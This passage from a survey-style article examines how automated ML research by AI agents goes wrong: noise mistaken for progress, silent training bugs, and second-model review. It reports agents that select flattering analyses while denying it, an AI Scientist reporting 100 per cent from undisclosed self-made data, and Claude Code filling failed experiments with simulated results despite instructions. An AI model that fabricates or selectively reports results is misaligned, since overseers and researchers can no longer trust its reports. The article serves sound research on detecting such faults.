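A keep-or-discard loop makes random variation look like progress. With 100 useless changes, the log will show about four "improvements" on average, one for each new best score, and they will add up to about 2.5*σ*. With 700, it will show about six. Karpathy's agent kept 20 of 700 changes, and together they also improved a larger model, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole set.

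In practice, some changes have real effects. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard result from statistics to estimate how much of the winner's lead is real. If the true effects have a standard deviation of *s* and the measurement noise has one of *e*, then, when the errors are independent, the real share is

*h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

If the true effects of the changes vary as much as the noise, half of the winning change's lead over the average change is real. If the standard deviation of the effects is only a quarter of the noise's, 6 per cent is real. An agent fine-tuning an already good model is closer to the second case, because most of the remaining changes do very little.

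Hu and Tang tested loops in which a language model rewrote its own instructions. Each round produced four versions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. When the loop scored every version on the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most rewrites after the first were harmful, so the loop had many chances to keep a version that had scored well only by luck.

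A loop can avoid much of this by measuring the noise first. *AutoScientists* (2026) did so on Karpathy's autoresearch task, estimating the variation between seeds at 0.001 val_bpb from seven pairs of runs. Its agents confirmed each improvement with several seeds. They accepted seven improvements in about 75 experiments and lowered val_bpb from 0.9948 to 0.9777. The total drop is about 17 times the noise, while the luckiest of 75 useless changes would appear to lower val_bpb by roughly 2.4 times the noise.

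### AlphaLab's ablations

The effect of removing part of an agent system also needs to be compared with random variation. Hogan and colleagues ran one AlphaLab campaign without each of two parts, using GPT-5.2 to improve a small language model. One campaign had no playbook, the shared file of lessons, and the other skipped the first phase, in which an agent studies the data and earlier research.

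| Version | Best val_bpb | Change from the main campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, main campaign | 0.9697 | |
| No playbook | 0.9941 | +0.024 |
| No exploration | 1.0908 | +0.121 |

From this table alone, both parts seem to help. But Hogan and colleagues also ran the full system's experiment phase five times with identical inputs, including the main campaign. The best scores from these runs were 0.964, 0.970, 1.006, 1.011 and 1.020, with a mean of 0.994 and a standard deviation of 0.025. The version without a playbook therefore matched the full system's mean. It looked worse only because it was compared with the main campaign, which was the second best of the five runs.

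Hogan and colleagues describe the result as a 2.5 per cent loss and explain that, without the playbook, agents had to rediscover earlier lessons. The explanation is plausible, but the difference may be random variation. Given the spread of the five runs, a sixth run of the full system could easily land anywhere between 0.92 and 1.07, so a single campaign without the playbook can neither establish an effect nor rule out a substantial one.

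The result without exploration, 1.0908, is 3.8 standard deviations above the mean and outside that range. This is fairly good evidence that exploration helps, though it comes from one campaign. The five repeats also reused the notes from a single exploration phase, so they do not show how much scores would vary if agents explored the data again each time.

Hogan and colleagues acknowledge that their single-run comparisons are "indicative rather than conclusive". To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.024, they would need about 17 campaigns with the playbook and 17 without. The language model alone would cost about $5,000.

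### False findings in agents' own analyses

An agent that analyses its own results can also choose the analysis that looks best. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test of one hypothesis fixed in advance would be significant about 5 per cent of the time. The agents reported a significant result in 54 to 98 per cent of cases. The rate was 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

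Some agents tried to correct for running several tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data. Their descriptions of their own behaviour were also unreliable, since some strongly favoured significant results while stating that they did not.

To correct the error, Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent, run it on many random subsets of the data, and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They then calculate *λ* by dividing how often it chooses that analysis when the result looks favourable by how often it chooses it overall. By Bayes' rule, the corrected *p*-value is *λ* times the reported one. One agent chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant as it did overall. At that ratio, a *p*-value of 0.03 becomes 0.07, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction reduced false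 findings to nearly 5 per cent, but it requires repeating the agent's whole analysis many times.

Those rates are probably higher than in a well-specified sweep, because the request for a compelling finding comes close to asking for selective reporting. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) reports a narrower test, in which eleven language models analysed experiments with no true effect. Over ten rounds, the models could revise only how they adjusted the data. When they saw all the results as they worked, they found false effects in 9.6 to 12.5 per cent of experiments. When they had to fix each version of the analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate fell to between 5.4 and 7.9 per cent.

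An agent may implement the same idea differently each time, and rerunning one program with different seeds does not measure that variation. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had agents write several programs for each idea, choose the most promising idea and keep its best program. They then had agents implement that idea again from scratch. In two different workflows, the chosen programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 points of accuracy, while the new programs beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35.

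These averages depend heavily on a few of the 18 tasks, and on a typical task the difference was only about 0.03 points. The study still gives a good reason to distinguish a program from the idea behind it. Most programs had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds, yet programs for the same idea typically differed by about one point. An agent could run a winning program with many seeds, get a stable score, and still wrongly credit the idea.

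### What the safeguards cost in runs

An agent can apply the usual safeguards automatically. The table estimates how much compute they require for an agent that has tried 100 settings of a new method, with one seed each, and is about to compare the method with a baseline.

| Safeguard | Main error it reduces | Extra training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Try 100 settings of the baseline too | Weak baseline | 100 |
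| Use three seeds for every setting of both methods | Lucky runs | 400 |
| Rerun only the two winners, with ten new seeds each | Lucky winners | 20 |
| Test the winners once on fresh data | Overused validation data | 0 |
| Reproduce a published baseline score with five seeds | Faulty baseline code | 5 |

Rerunning only the winners takes much less compute than repeating everything, and it removes most of the bias because the new scores played no part in the choice. An agent should discard the winning score and report only the new ones. When Melis and colleagues reran their best models, the original scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. Even with the same seed, small differences in the order of arithmetic operations caused almost as much variation as a new seed.

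Smaller differences take more seeds to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *Δ* at the usual 5 per cent level, each version needs roughly 16 × (*σ*/*Δ*)² runs. A difference twice the size of the noise, *σ*, takes four seeds per version, one equal to the noise takes 16, and one half its size takes 64. Three seeds, a common choice, can confirm only large effects. If the agent writes new code for each test, some of the compute should go to fresh implementations rather than more seeds. Ning and colleagues calculate that one seed per program is the best use of compute unless writing a program takes about ten times as much as running another seed.

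*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that checks whether an apparent improvement could be random variation before accepting it. The system first runs a fixed baseline with several seeds to measure the noise. It then reruns a promising candidate with new seeds and accepts it only if it is better by at least twice the measured noise and meets a safety limit. If the noise estimate is accurate, a useless change will pass this test about 2 per cent of the time or less.

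Testing on fresh data requires no extra training runs, but the data work only once. An agent that keeps checking results on the test set is using it as more validation data, the problem behind the gap between validation and test results on MLE-bench. Small test sets also leave a lot of uncertainty. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about six points. The final report has to state how the agent used each set of data. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) includes a case in which a coding agent's report left out a warning that the same validation set had been used both to select and to evaluate the model.

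Reproducing a published score shows that the baseline code does roughly what the original did, including anything the original did badly. An agent that matched the published 69.0 for the LSTM would have had a correct implementation but a very weak baseline. An agent that reproduced Sophia's AdamW results with the original code would have reproduced the poor shuffling too. The check is therefore most useful as a test of the code, and the agent still has to tune the baseline afterwards.

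Agents may be able to supply the missing baselines. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to build a reasonable baseline for each of 36 published scientific studies that introduced deep-learning methods. Each attempt could run one script for up to 30 minutes without a GPU. On a scale where 0 is a trivial guess and 1 is the published method, the median baseline scored 0.955, and 12 of the 36 matched or beat the published method.

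Most of these baselines were ordinary methods such as ensembles of decision trees, although some were neural networks. The task instructions usually included the published score, which gave the agent a target. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Still, five short attempts per study used very little compute compared with training the original models, and for a third of these studies they were enough to cast doubt on whether the new method was better than a simple alternative.

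## Tests of automatic checks for silent bugs

More seeds and a well-tuned baseline do not help if the code runs a different experiment from the one planned. Automatic checks can find some of these silent bugs. The best quick test of a model detects most bugs that researchers inject into the model. However, most real silent bugs are outside the model, and finding them usually requires comparing the code with the plan or with a program known to work.

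*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent training errors with known causes. Users' own code and the training framework each caused 32 per cent of them. The rest came mainly from mathematical operations, hardware and compilers. An agent can therefore get wrong results from a faulty library even when its own code is correct.

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,168 closed reports about Keras, a popular deep-learning library, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one, a small model reached 100 per cent accuracy after training, but its accuracy fell back to 50 per cent, its level before training, when the user saved and reloaded the model. The program still reported a loss of zero. An agent that reloads its best model for a final test could hit such a bug and wrongly conclude that the model had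 memorized its training data.

### What each check can detect

The table lists the main checks. All except the training monitor need only a model and one batch of examples, so an agent can run them before training.

| Check | What it does | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | Runs one training step and confirms that the loss is a finite number | Crashes and invalid numbers |
| Overfitting one batch | Trains on the same few examples until the loss falls | A learning rate of zero, or a loss with no connection to the model |
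| Initial loss | Compares the loss before training with that of random guessing | Badly scaled starting parameters |
| Gradient flow | Confirms that every trainable parameter receives a gradient | A layer that the program never uses |
| Optimizer coverage | Confirms that the training algorithm has every trainable parameter | A new layer that the training algorithm never updates |
| Batch independence | Replaces one example and confirms that predictions for the others stay the same | Examples that affect one another by mistake |
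| Input dependency | Confirms that every part of the input affects the output | Features or masks that the model ignores |
| Training monitor | Tracks the loss, gradients and parameters during a run | Stalled or unstable training |

The initial loss check compares an untrained classifier's loss with the loss from guessing evenly among the classes. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. Guessing evenly among *C* classes makes *p* = 1/*C*, so the loss is ln *C*, or 2.30 for ten classes. In the tests for *torchtest2*, a tool that combines 18 checks, two standard types of image network started at two to six times that value because they gave high probabilities to wrong classes before any training.

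Checks of gradient flow and optimizer coverage catch different mistakes. A gradient indicates how to change a parameter, and the optimizer (the training algorithm) makes the change. Suppose a programmer sets up the optimizer and then replaces the model's last layer. The new layer receives gradients, so it passes the gradient-flow check, but the optimizer still holds the old layer's parameters and never updates the new one.

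To check gradient flow without a loss function, *torchtest2* must reduce the model's outputs to one number. Adding the outputs fails if they are probabilities, because the sum is always 1 and every parameter appears to have no effect. The tool therefore multiplies each output by a fixed random weight before adding, so a parameter that changes the probabilities almost always changes the total.

The batch independence check found a real bug in GCViT, an image network in the widely used timm library. The code matched information from one image with parts of another, so a prediction depended on which other images were in the batch. The outputs, whose average size was 0.21, shifted by up to 0.01. The loss and accuracy curves do not reveal the bug. An agent that evaluated two versions of the network with different batch sizes could mistake an effect of the bug for a difference between the versions.

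### Detection on 191 unseen models

*torchtest2* first tuned its tool on 103 models, using 17 types of injected bug. The tool wrongly failed 21 of the healthy models at first, and fixes reduced that to four. *torchtest2* then froze the code and tested it on 191 models of kinds not used in tuning. Injecting 15 of the bug types into these models produced 2,561 faulty ones.

A detection counted only if the healthy version of the same model passed the same check. Without this rule, a check that flagged every model would score 100 per cent.

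| Method | Injected bugs detected | Healthy models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *torchtest2* | 78% | 6% |
| Training monitor | 48% | 13% |
| Older unit checks (torchtest, 2019) | 40% | 24% |
| Overfitting one batch | 22% | 0% |
| Smoke test | 0% | 0% |

The new tool beat the other methods by a wide margin, but the comparison favours it in some ways. Its developer chose the bug types and designed checks for them, and also rebuilt the training monitor from published descriptions and set its thresholds. Still, the results on unseen models are good evidence that the tool works on new architectures, at least for these kinds of bug. A full check took about a second on a typical model in the first group, which is negligible even compared with a five-minute training run.

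### Why a falling loss hides bugs

The detection rates for individual bugs show why memorizing one batch, a common piece of advice, misses so much:

| Injected bug | *torchtest2* | Training monitor | Overfitting one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning rate is zero | 94% | 87% | 96% |
| The program never calls one layer | 94% | 87% | 0% |
| The optimizer lacks the last layer | 94% | 87% | 2% |
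| A layer meant to stay frozen changes | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Half of the input never reaches the model | 98% | 9% | 0% |
| The model ignores its attention mask | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Examples in a batch affect one another | 61% | 2% | 0% |
| Starting parameters are ten times too large | 16% | 29% | 0% |
| Dropout stays on during evaluation | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Only the first of these bugs stops learning altogether. With the others, the working parts of the network can still lower the loss. A model that receives half of each image can usually memorize a few images from that half. If the last layer is missing from the optimizer, the earlier layers can adapt to its fixed weights. The model may end up worse than it should be, but without a correct version for comparison, an agent can't know how much lower the loss could have gone.

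The result of an overfitting test also depends on how far the loss must fall. The simple test passes if the loss falls by at least 10 per cent in 100 steps, while the version in *torchtest2* warns unless it falls by 90 per cent. When the output layer was accidentally frozen, the simple test passed but the *torchtest2* version gave a warning.

Warnings also explain the tool's poor result on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and should normally stop during evaluation. Some researchers leave it on deliberately, so *torchtest2* issues a warning instead of a failure. It issued this warning for 70 per cent of the models with the bug. If every new or more serious alert counts as a detection, the tool detected 90 per cent of all the injected bugs.

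The 90 per cent figure applies only if the user also has a report on the healthy model, because 23 per cent of healthy models also receive a warning or failure. An agent running an ablation often has such a report. It can check the baseline, remove the component, check again and investigate only the new alerts.

### Most real bugs are out of reach

Injected bugs may not resemble the mistakes people make. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) examined five collections of faults and found that only a minority met its conditions for realism. Collections also overlap, so good results on two test sets may not be independent evidence. For example, 34 of the 52 faults used to test DeepFD, a tool for diagnosing faulty training programs, came from the test set of an earlier tool.

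*torchtest2*'s developer therefore looked for real bugs in two outside collections. One contained 28 PyTorch problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Thirteen caused crashes, six involved no bug, and nine were silent bugs. Only three of the nine could be caught by a test that receives just a model and one batch. The tool flagged all three, one with only a warning.

The other six were in the surrounding code. One program shuffled the inputs and their labels separately, so most examples had the wrong label. A network can memorize a small batch of wrong labels, so such a program could pass the overfitting test.

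The second collection was a set of 18 public errors from TrainCheck, a tool that Jiang and Zhou's team built. *torchtest2* could in principle detect three of them. The developer recreated two of those three, and *torchtest2* gave a warning for both. The other 15 included parallel data loaders that supplied identical data because they shared a random seed, and data lost between GPUs.

Together the two collections contain 27 silent bugs, of which *torchtest2* could detect six, or 22 per cent. The bugs are not a random sample of those in agents' experiments, and the ones in TrainCheck's collection come mostly from complex systems with several GPUs. Even so, a clean report from *torchtest2* is weak evidence that the program loads the right data or computes the score correctly.

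### How many alarms are real?

An alarm is more likely to point to an actual fault when bugs are more common. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 new models, of which 100 are faulty, and all the faults are of the kinds in the test. With a detection rate of 78 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent, *torchtest2* would flag 78 of the faulty models and 54 of the 900 healthy ones. So 78 of the 132 alarms, or 59 per cent, would point to an actual fault.

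In general, if a fraction *f* of models is faulty, *d* is the detection rate and *a* is the alarm rate on healthy models, the share of alarms that point to a fault is

*fd* / (*fd* + (1 − *f*)*a*)

| Situation | Alarms on faulty models | Alarms on healthy models | Share pointing to a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| *torchtest2*, 10% faulty | 78 | 54 | 59% |
| *torchtest2*, 1% faulty | 8 | 59 | 12% |
| Training monitor, 10% faulty | 48 | 117 | 29% |
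| Overfitting one batch, 10% faulty | 22 | 0 | 100% |

These figures are too optimistic for real bugs. If only 22 of the 100 faults are of a kind the tool can detect, it would catch about 17 of them and still raise 54 false alarms. Fewer than a quarter of its alarms would then point to a fault, and 83 faulty models would pass.

Some of the 54 other alarms would still be informative, because "healthy" in this test only means that nobody had injected a bug. Of the 14 unmodified models that failed with at least one of three seeds, the tool correctly described a real property of eight. Three of those eight did not use their attention mask, which marks filler positions, so adding filler changed their predictions. Of the remaining six alarms, five were mistakes and one came from the small configuration used in the test.

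An agent that must clear every alarm before training could break a healthy experiment. CLIP, which learns to match images with texts, fails the batch independence check because its loss compares every image with every text in the batch. The model learns from these comparisons, so an agent that removed them to pass the check would break its training. It would be safer to let an alarm trigger an investigation, and to stop a run automatically only for checks that almost never flag healthy models.

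### What training curves reveal

Training monitors can find problems that appear only after many steps. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2022) presents TheDeepChecker, which checks the data and starting parameters, tries to fit a single batch, and then monitors the full training run. On injected faults and 20 real faulty programs, it covered more bugs than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, which applies rules to training logs. It also detected unstable learning more accurately.

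*Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) is a much larger test of what the curves contain. Jahan took 59 programs from Stack Overflow, fixed them, and created faulty versions using 27 kinds of code change, such as a bad learning rate, the wrong loss or a missing activation function. The dataset has 9,845 faulty runs and 4,382 correct ones. For every epoch, it records the loss, the accuracy and 26 other measurements, including the size of the gradients.

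Jahan then trained simple classifiers to tell faulty runs from correct ones, and tested them on programs that were not in the training data. One of them, a random forest, had an F1 score of 0.816 when it used measurements from the last epoch. Labelling every run faulty gives a slightly higher score, 0.818, because 69 per cent of the runs are faulty. The Matthews correlation coefficient is a fairer measure, because it is 0 for a classifier that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The random forest scored 0.150 with the last epoch and 0.227 with the whole run.

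So the full curve contains more information than the final values, but neither separates faulty runs from correct ones well. This is partly because faults in the layers, the optimizer or the regularization (methods that discourage memorization) typically produced loss curves close to those of healthy runs, and runs with bad hyperparameters typically started with a high loss but recovered within about seven epochs.

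Jahan retrained each faulty program 15 times and kept the fault only if accuracy differed significantly from the original's, by at least half a standard deviation. Repeated runs of both versions therefore reveal every fault in the dataset, but one run of an unfamiliar program often does not. An agent is much better able to detect such faults if it has a trusted baseline than if it has only a single curve to inspect. However, Jahan did not tune the classifiers, and the dataset contains no transformers, so a better monitor might do well on current language models.

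A more basic problem is that monitors can't distinguish a bug from a planned ablation without access to the experiment plan. Deep4ge counts removing an activation function or swapping the optimizer as a fault, but a researcher may make either change deliberately, and the training curve is the same in both cases.

### Rules inferred from good runs

TrainCheck looks inside the training program instead of at its loss. It infers rules from programs that work, then checks whether a new run breaks them:

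1. It runs trusted example programs and records their function calls and the changes to the model and optimizer.
2. It uses templates to propose rules. One template covers values that must stay equal, and another covers events that must happen during a function call. For example, an optimizer step must change the model's parameters.
3. It tests each proposed rule on the records and sorts the cases into those where the rule holds and those where it fails.
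4. It looks for conditions that separate the two groups. If it finds them, it attaches them to the rule, and otherwise it discards the rule.
5. During a new run, it tests the rule whenever the conditions apply.

The training of the language model BLOOM shows why the conditions are essential. In 2022, engineers trained this 176-billion-parameter model on 384 GPUs. They split its large layers among GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of the small normalization layers. A bug in gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, affected those copies differently, and their values slowly diverged. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the bug went unnoticed for ten days.

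A rule that parameters on different GPUs must be equal could catch this bug. In the example runs, that rule failed 38 times for every time it held, because most parameters were slices of a larger layer and were supposed to differ. A method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck inferred from a run on just two GPUs that the rule held whenever the parameters were copies instead of slices. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug, TrainCheck detected it one step after it took effect.

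In a test on 20 real silent errors, the tool TrainCheck caught 18, each within one training step of the cause. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy and gradient size caught two in total, both cases in which the model had stopped learning completely. TrainCheck also helped find six new bugs.

One of the two errors TrainCheck missed would be serious in a sweep. The program miscalculated the number of training steps when it used gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches to imitate a large one, so training stopped too early. A sweep that used gradient accumulation for its larger batch sizes could give them less training and make them look worse than they are. TrainCheck does not track ordinary Python numbers such as a step count, but a simple comparison of planned and completed steps would catch the error.

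The score of 18 out of 20 may overstate how well the tool would do on new errors. The team designed the rule templates after studying earlier silent errors, and six of the 20 test cases came from that study. The tool does not cover poor hyperparameter choices and cannot analyse code that PyTorch's compiler has optimized.

False alarms were rare when Jiang and colleagues tried the rules on programs without known bugs. With five or six example programs of the same type, the false-alarm rate was below 2 per cent. If that rate applies to each rule separately, a program checked against 100 rules could raise up to two false alarms. When the team applied rules from one type of program to the others, the rate rose for only one of the four types, from 0.65 to 2.62 per cent. A faulty run can also raise many irrelevant alarms. In one of the newly found bugs, a run broke 100 rules, and 48 of those violations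 were irrelevant. Some of the irrelevant rules required a constant from the example program, such as a dropout rate of 0.5, which any sweep over dropout would deliberately change.

TrainCheck infers rules from earlier runs, and a long campaign produces many such runs. Rules inferred from two earlier runs of the same program under other settings caught an average of 91 per cent of the errors that TrainCheck could detect, but those earlier runs did not contain the error. If every run in a campaign has the same bug, TrainCheck will treat the faulty behaviour as normal.

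### Comparing one step with a trusted program

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) checks a program that trains on many GPUs by comparing it with a simpler version that runs on one. Both versions start with the same parameters and data and run for a single training step. TTrace then compares their intermediate results layer by layer.

The two versions never match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. TTrace therefore has to separate rounding errors from bugs. For a set of values *A* in the trusted version and *B* in the other, it calculates the relative difference

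‖*A* − *B*‖ / ‖*A*‖

where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a set of numbers. To find out how large a harmless difference can be, it runs the trusted version twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the input. These changes are about as large as a rounding error, so they show how much the network amplifies such errors. In the examples that the team plotted, rounding errors were about as large as the precision of the number format, and errors from bugs were about 100 times larger.

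TTrace detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in widely used training software from NVIDIA. It detected one of the known bugs in 54 seconds. Detecting the same bug by watching the loss would have taken 6 hours and 40 minutes, because the faulty run took about 4,000 steps to differ from the correct one by 3 per cent. Many of the short runs in a sweep would have ended long before then. To locate a bug, TTrace gives each part of the network the same input in the faulty and correct versions, so that an error in one layer cannot spread to the next.

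The method needs a trusted version that fits on one device, and users have to describe how their program divides the model. It also cannot detect a mistake that both versions share. *OpGuard* describes a stricter comparison that ByteDance uses. It controls harmless randomness, then looks for the first point where two runs stop matching bit for bit. ByteDance has used it to diagnose more than twenty problems in its training runs, including some that existing checks had missed.

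An agent could use the same idea on one GPU. If it rewrites a training script only to make it faster, one training step should give the same results in both scripts, apart from rounding. If it removes a component for an ablation, the values calculated before that component in the first forward pass should stay the same, and the values after it should change. If nothing changes, the agent has probably not removed the component from the calculation.

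### Checks for the four bugs in the dashcam campaign

Nobody has tested these tools on the four bugs that people fixed in Li's campaign. Each bug's description suggests that a short test comparing the code with the plan could have caught it. A test of the model on one prepared batch would probably have missed most of them.

| Fault | Check | Result if the code is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation used the wrong division of the data | Compare the videos that the code loads with the planned lists | The lists match, and no video is in two of them |
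| The code ignored the choice of loss | Change only the loss, with the same parameters and batch | The loss changes by a predictable amount |
| The code always averaged over frames | Change only the pooling method | The model's outputs change |
| Evaluation processed videos differently from training | Send one video through both sets of processing code | The model receives identical inputs |

Checking for overlap with the training data can miss the first fault. If the code loads the validation videos instead of the test videos, neither list overlaps with the training data, and only a comparison with the planned list reveals the mistake. Matching identifiers also misses near-copies, such as two clips of the same drive under different names.

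The initial loss check would have exposed the ignored loss before training began. Li's models chose between two classes, so a model that starts near even odds should have an ordinary loss of about ln 2, or 0.69. Focal loss with *γ* = 3 is an eighth of that, about 0.09 before any constant factor, so a starting loss of 0.69 would have shown that the run was not using focal loss. The expected value has to come from the planned configuration, because a check that always used ln 2 would have passed the faulty code and flagged the correct code.

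The pooling test needs more care because attention pooling has its own parameters, and creating them uses up random numbers. Two runs with the same seed could then start with different values for the other parameters and give different outputs, even if the code ignored the pooling choice. Copying the shared parameters from one model to the other avoids this. The gradient flow check should also flag an attention layer that the code creates but never uses.

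An agent comparing how videos are processed must first switch off deliberate differences, such as random changes to the training images. It can then compare the two inputs number by number, including the padding. *torchtest2* could not make this comparison because it receives a batch the program has already processed.

These tests would have taken little compute. Li's search space had roughly 15 to 20 dimensions, so changing each setting once would have added about 20 very short runs before a campaign of more than 10,000. The agent would have to repeat the tests whenever it edited the relevant code. Some settings need more than one step to take effect. The learning rate cannot change the first prediction, and a schedule that lowers it late in training may not matter for thousands of steps. For such settings, it is easier to record the value the program uses at each step and compare it with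 the plan.

A setting can also have no effect when the code is correct, as when damping made no difference with binary word counts. If the code swaps two settings, changing either one still changes the run, so the test would pass although both labels in the results were wrong. Checking that the change has the predicted size, as with focal loss, is therefore a stronger test than checking that something changed.

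## Review of experiments by a second model

A second language model can read the plan, code and results of every experiment together. A reviewer needs all three to notice errors that depend on what the experiment was meant to show, such as correctly calculating average accuracy when the research question was about accuracy on rare cases. Fixed software checks can miss these errors because they only apply rules written in advance. In tests, however, model reviewers miss many faults and raise many false alarms.

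### AlphaLab's builder, critic and tester

A mistake in AlphaLab's evaluation code would affect every later experiment, so Hogan and colleagues divide the job of writing it among three agents:

1. The builder writes the code that loads the data, divides it and calculates the scores.
2. The critic starts without any record of the builder's reasoning. It reads the code for leaked data, errors in the metric and look-ahead bias, which means using information that would not yet exist at the time of a forecast. If it finds a serious problem, the builder revises the code.
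3. When the critic has no serious objection left, the tester writes and runs automatic tests. The loop ends when they all pass or when it reaches a limit on rounds.

In the exchange-rate campaign, the critic caught a look-ahead bug. The code measured how much a rate had fluctuated recently, but it included the current day's closing price, which a forecaster would not have had. A bug like this doesn't stop the code from running and may even improve the score.

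The critic found two problems in the traffic campaign. With a long enough input window, the first forecast could receive some of the hours it was supposed to predict. The second problem was in a metric that divides a model's error by the error of a simple forecast that repeats an earlier value. The builder used the value from a week before, while the standard benchmark uses the value from a day before. Both choices are reasonable, so a reviewer has to know the benchmark to spot the error.

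Review rounds need a limit because a model told to find problems will always find something. Hogan and colleagues report that all the substantive problems were gone within five to ten rounds, and that later objections were stylistic or inconsequential. Without a limit, the builder would keep changing code that already worked.

Some evaluation errors still got through, including the probable leak in the electricity campaign and the smoke-test scores on the leaderboard. The critic may have missed both because it reviews the evaluation code once, before the campaign. The electricity leak was probably in how experiments prepared their inputs, and the smoke-test scores appeared only after experiments had started. The critic also approved the exchange-rate evaluation despite its five trades per currency. Hogan and colleagues do not count the critic's misses or false alarms, so these cases show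 what errors it can catch but not how often it catches them.

### Reviewing the paper, or the logs and code as well

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured both rates in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They first tested whether two systems that run experiments and write papers, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, make four kinds of mistake. The systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, a task that Luo and colleagues invented so that no model could have seen it in training.

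- *Inappropriate benchmark selection* means choosing datasets that make a method look good. The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets. When the AI Scientist could see the best earlier scores, 47 per cent of its choices were from the easiest group, compared with 18 per cent when it could not. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list.
- *Data leakage* means that information from the test data reaches training. Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels at random, so an honest test score could hardly exceed 80 or 70 per cent. Neither system trained on the test data. But some runs of the AI Scientist reported 100 per cent, because it had used a smaller dataset or made its own, and its papers did not always disclose this.
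- *Metric misuse* means reporting whichever measure looks better. The systems had two equally valid measures, one of which the flipped labels lowered more. They did not favour the flattering one, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first.
- *Post-hoc selection bias* means choosing what to report by its test score. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the best on validation data became the worst on test data. The AI Scientist had chosen the best experiment on validation data 82 per cent of the time, but after the reversal it did so only 32 per cent of the time. It chose the worst one 49 per cent of the time.

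Luo and colleagues then asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. The model received rules for recognizing that fault and either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Detected, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Detected, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
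|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the model flagged faulty and sound projects almost equally often, and its overall accuracy was 51 per cent, close to chance. Adding the logs and code raised accuracy to 74 per cent. Luo and colleagues report a *p*-value below 10⁻⁷ for every fault, but their accuracy figures imply about 0.002 for benchmark selection and 0.001 for post-hoc selection, so those improvements are still significant.

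The model received the logs and code together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Natural examples of leakage were scarce, so Luo and colleagues planted leaks in the code and changed the logs to match. The leakage figures may be too favourable because a real leak may leave no such trace in the logs.

If one experiment in ten leaked test data, only 30 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's leakage alarms would be correct, even when it could see the logs and code. The model is old, and a current one would probably do better. The exact rates are likely to go out of date sooner than the finding that seeing the logs and code helps the reviewer.

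A paper sometimes contains enough evidence for a second model to detect leakage. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several models independently identified leakage in a published gesture-recognition study from its evaluation method, learning curves and reported scores. This is a single case, with no sound papers for comparison. Leakage is common, though. *scicode-lint* (2026), which presents a tool for finding such errors in scientific code, cites a count of 329 affected papers in 17 fields.

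### Results from experiments that never ran

A reviewer's most basic task is to check whether the reported experiment took place. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 open-ended research tasks and had Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the planned experiment. The paper's summary gives this as "80%", but with ten tasks the true rate could be from about 44 to 97 per cent.

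In the case that Chen and colleagues traced through the logs, the experiment had failed to run, and the agent completed the report with simulated results, which masked the failure. They found that agents did this even when explicitly told not to.

Human reviewers caught some of these cases by reading the paper. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 where it should have scored about 0.5. The automatic judge, made up of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could also read the code and logs, and it found more cases than the human reviewers. Chen and colleagues do not report how often it wrongly flagged a genuine experiment. They found that its scores differed from a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' scores differed from each other, but similar scores do not show that it finds the same errors.

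### Errors planted in machine-learning papers

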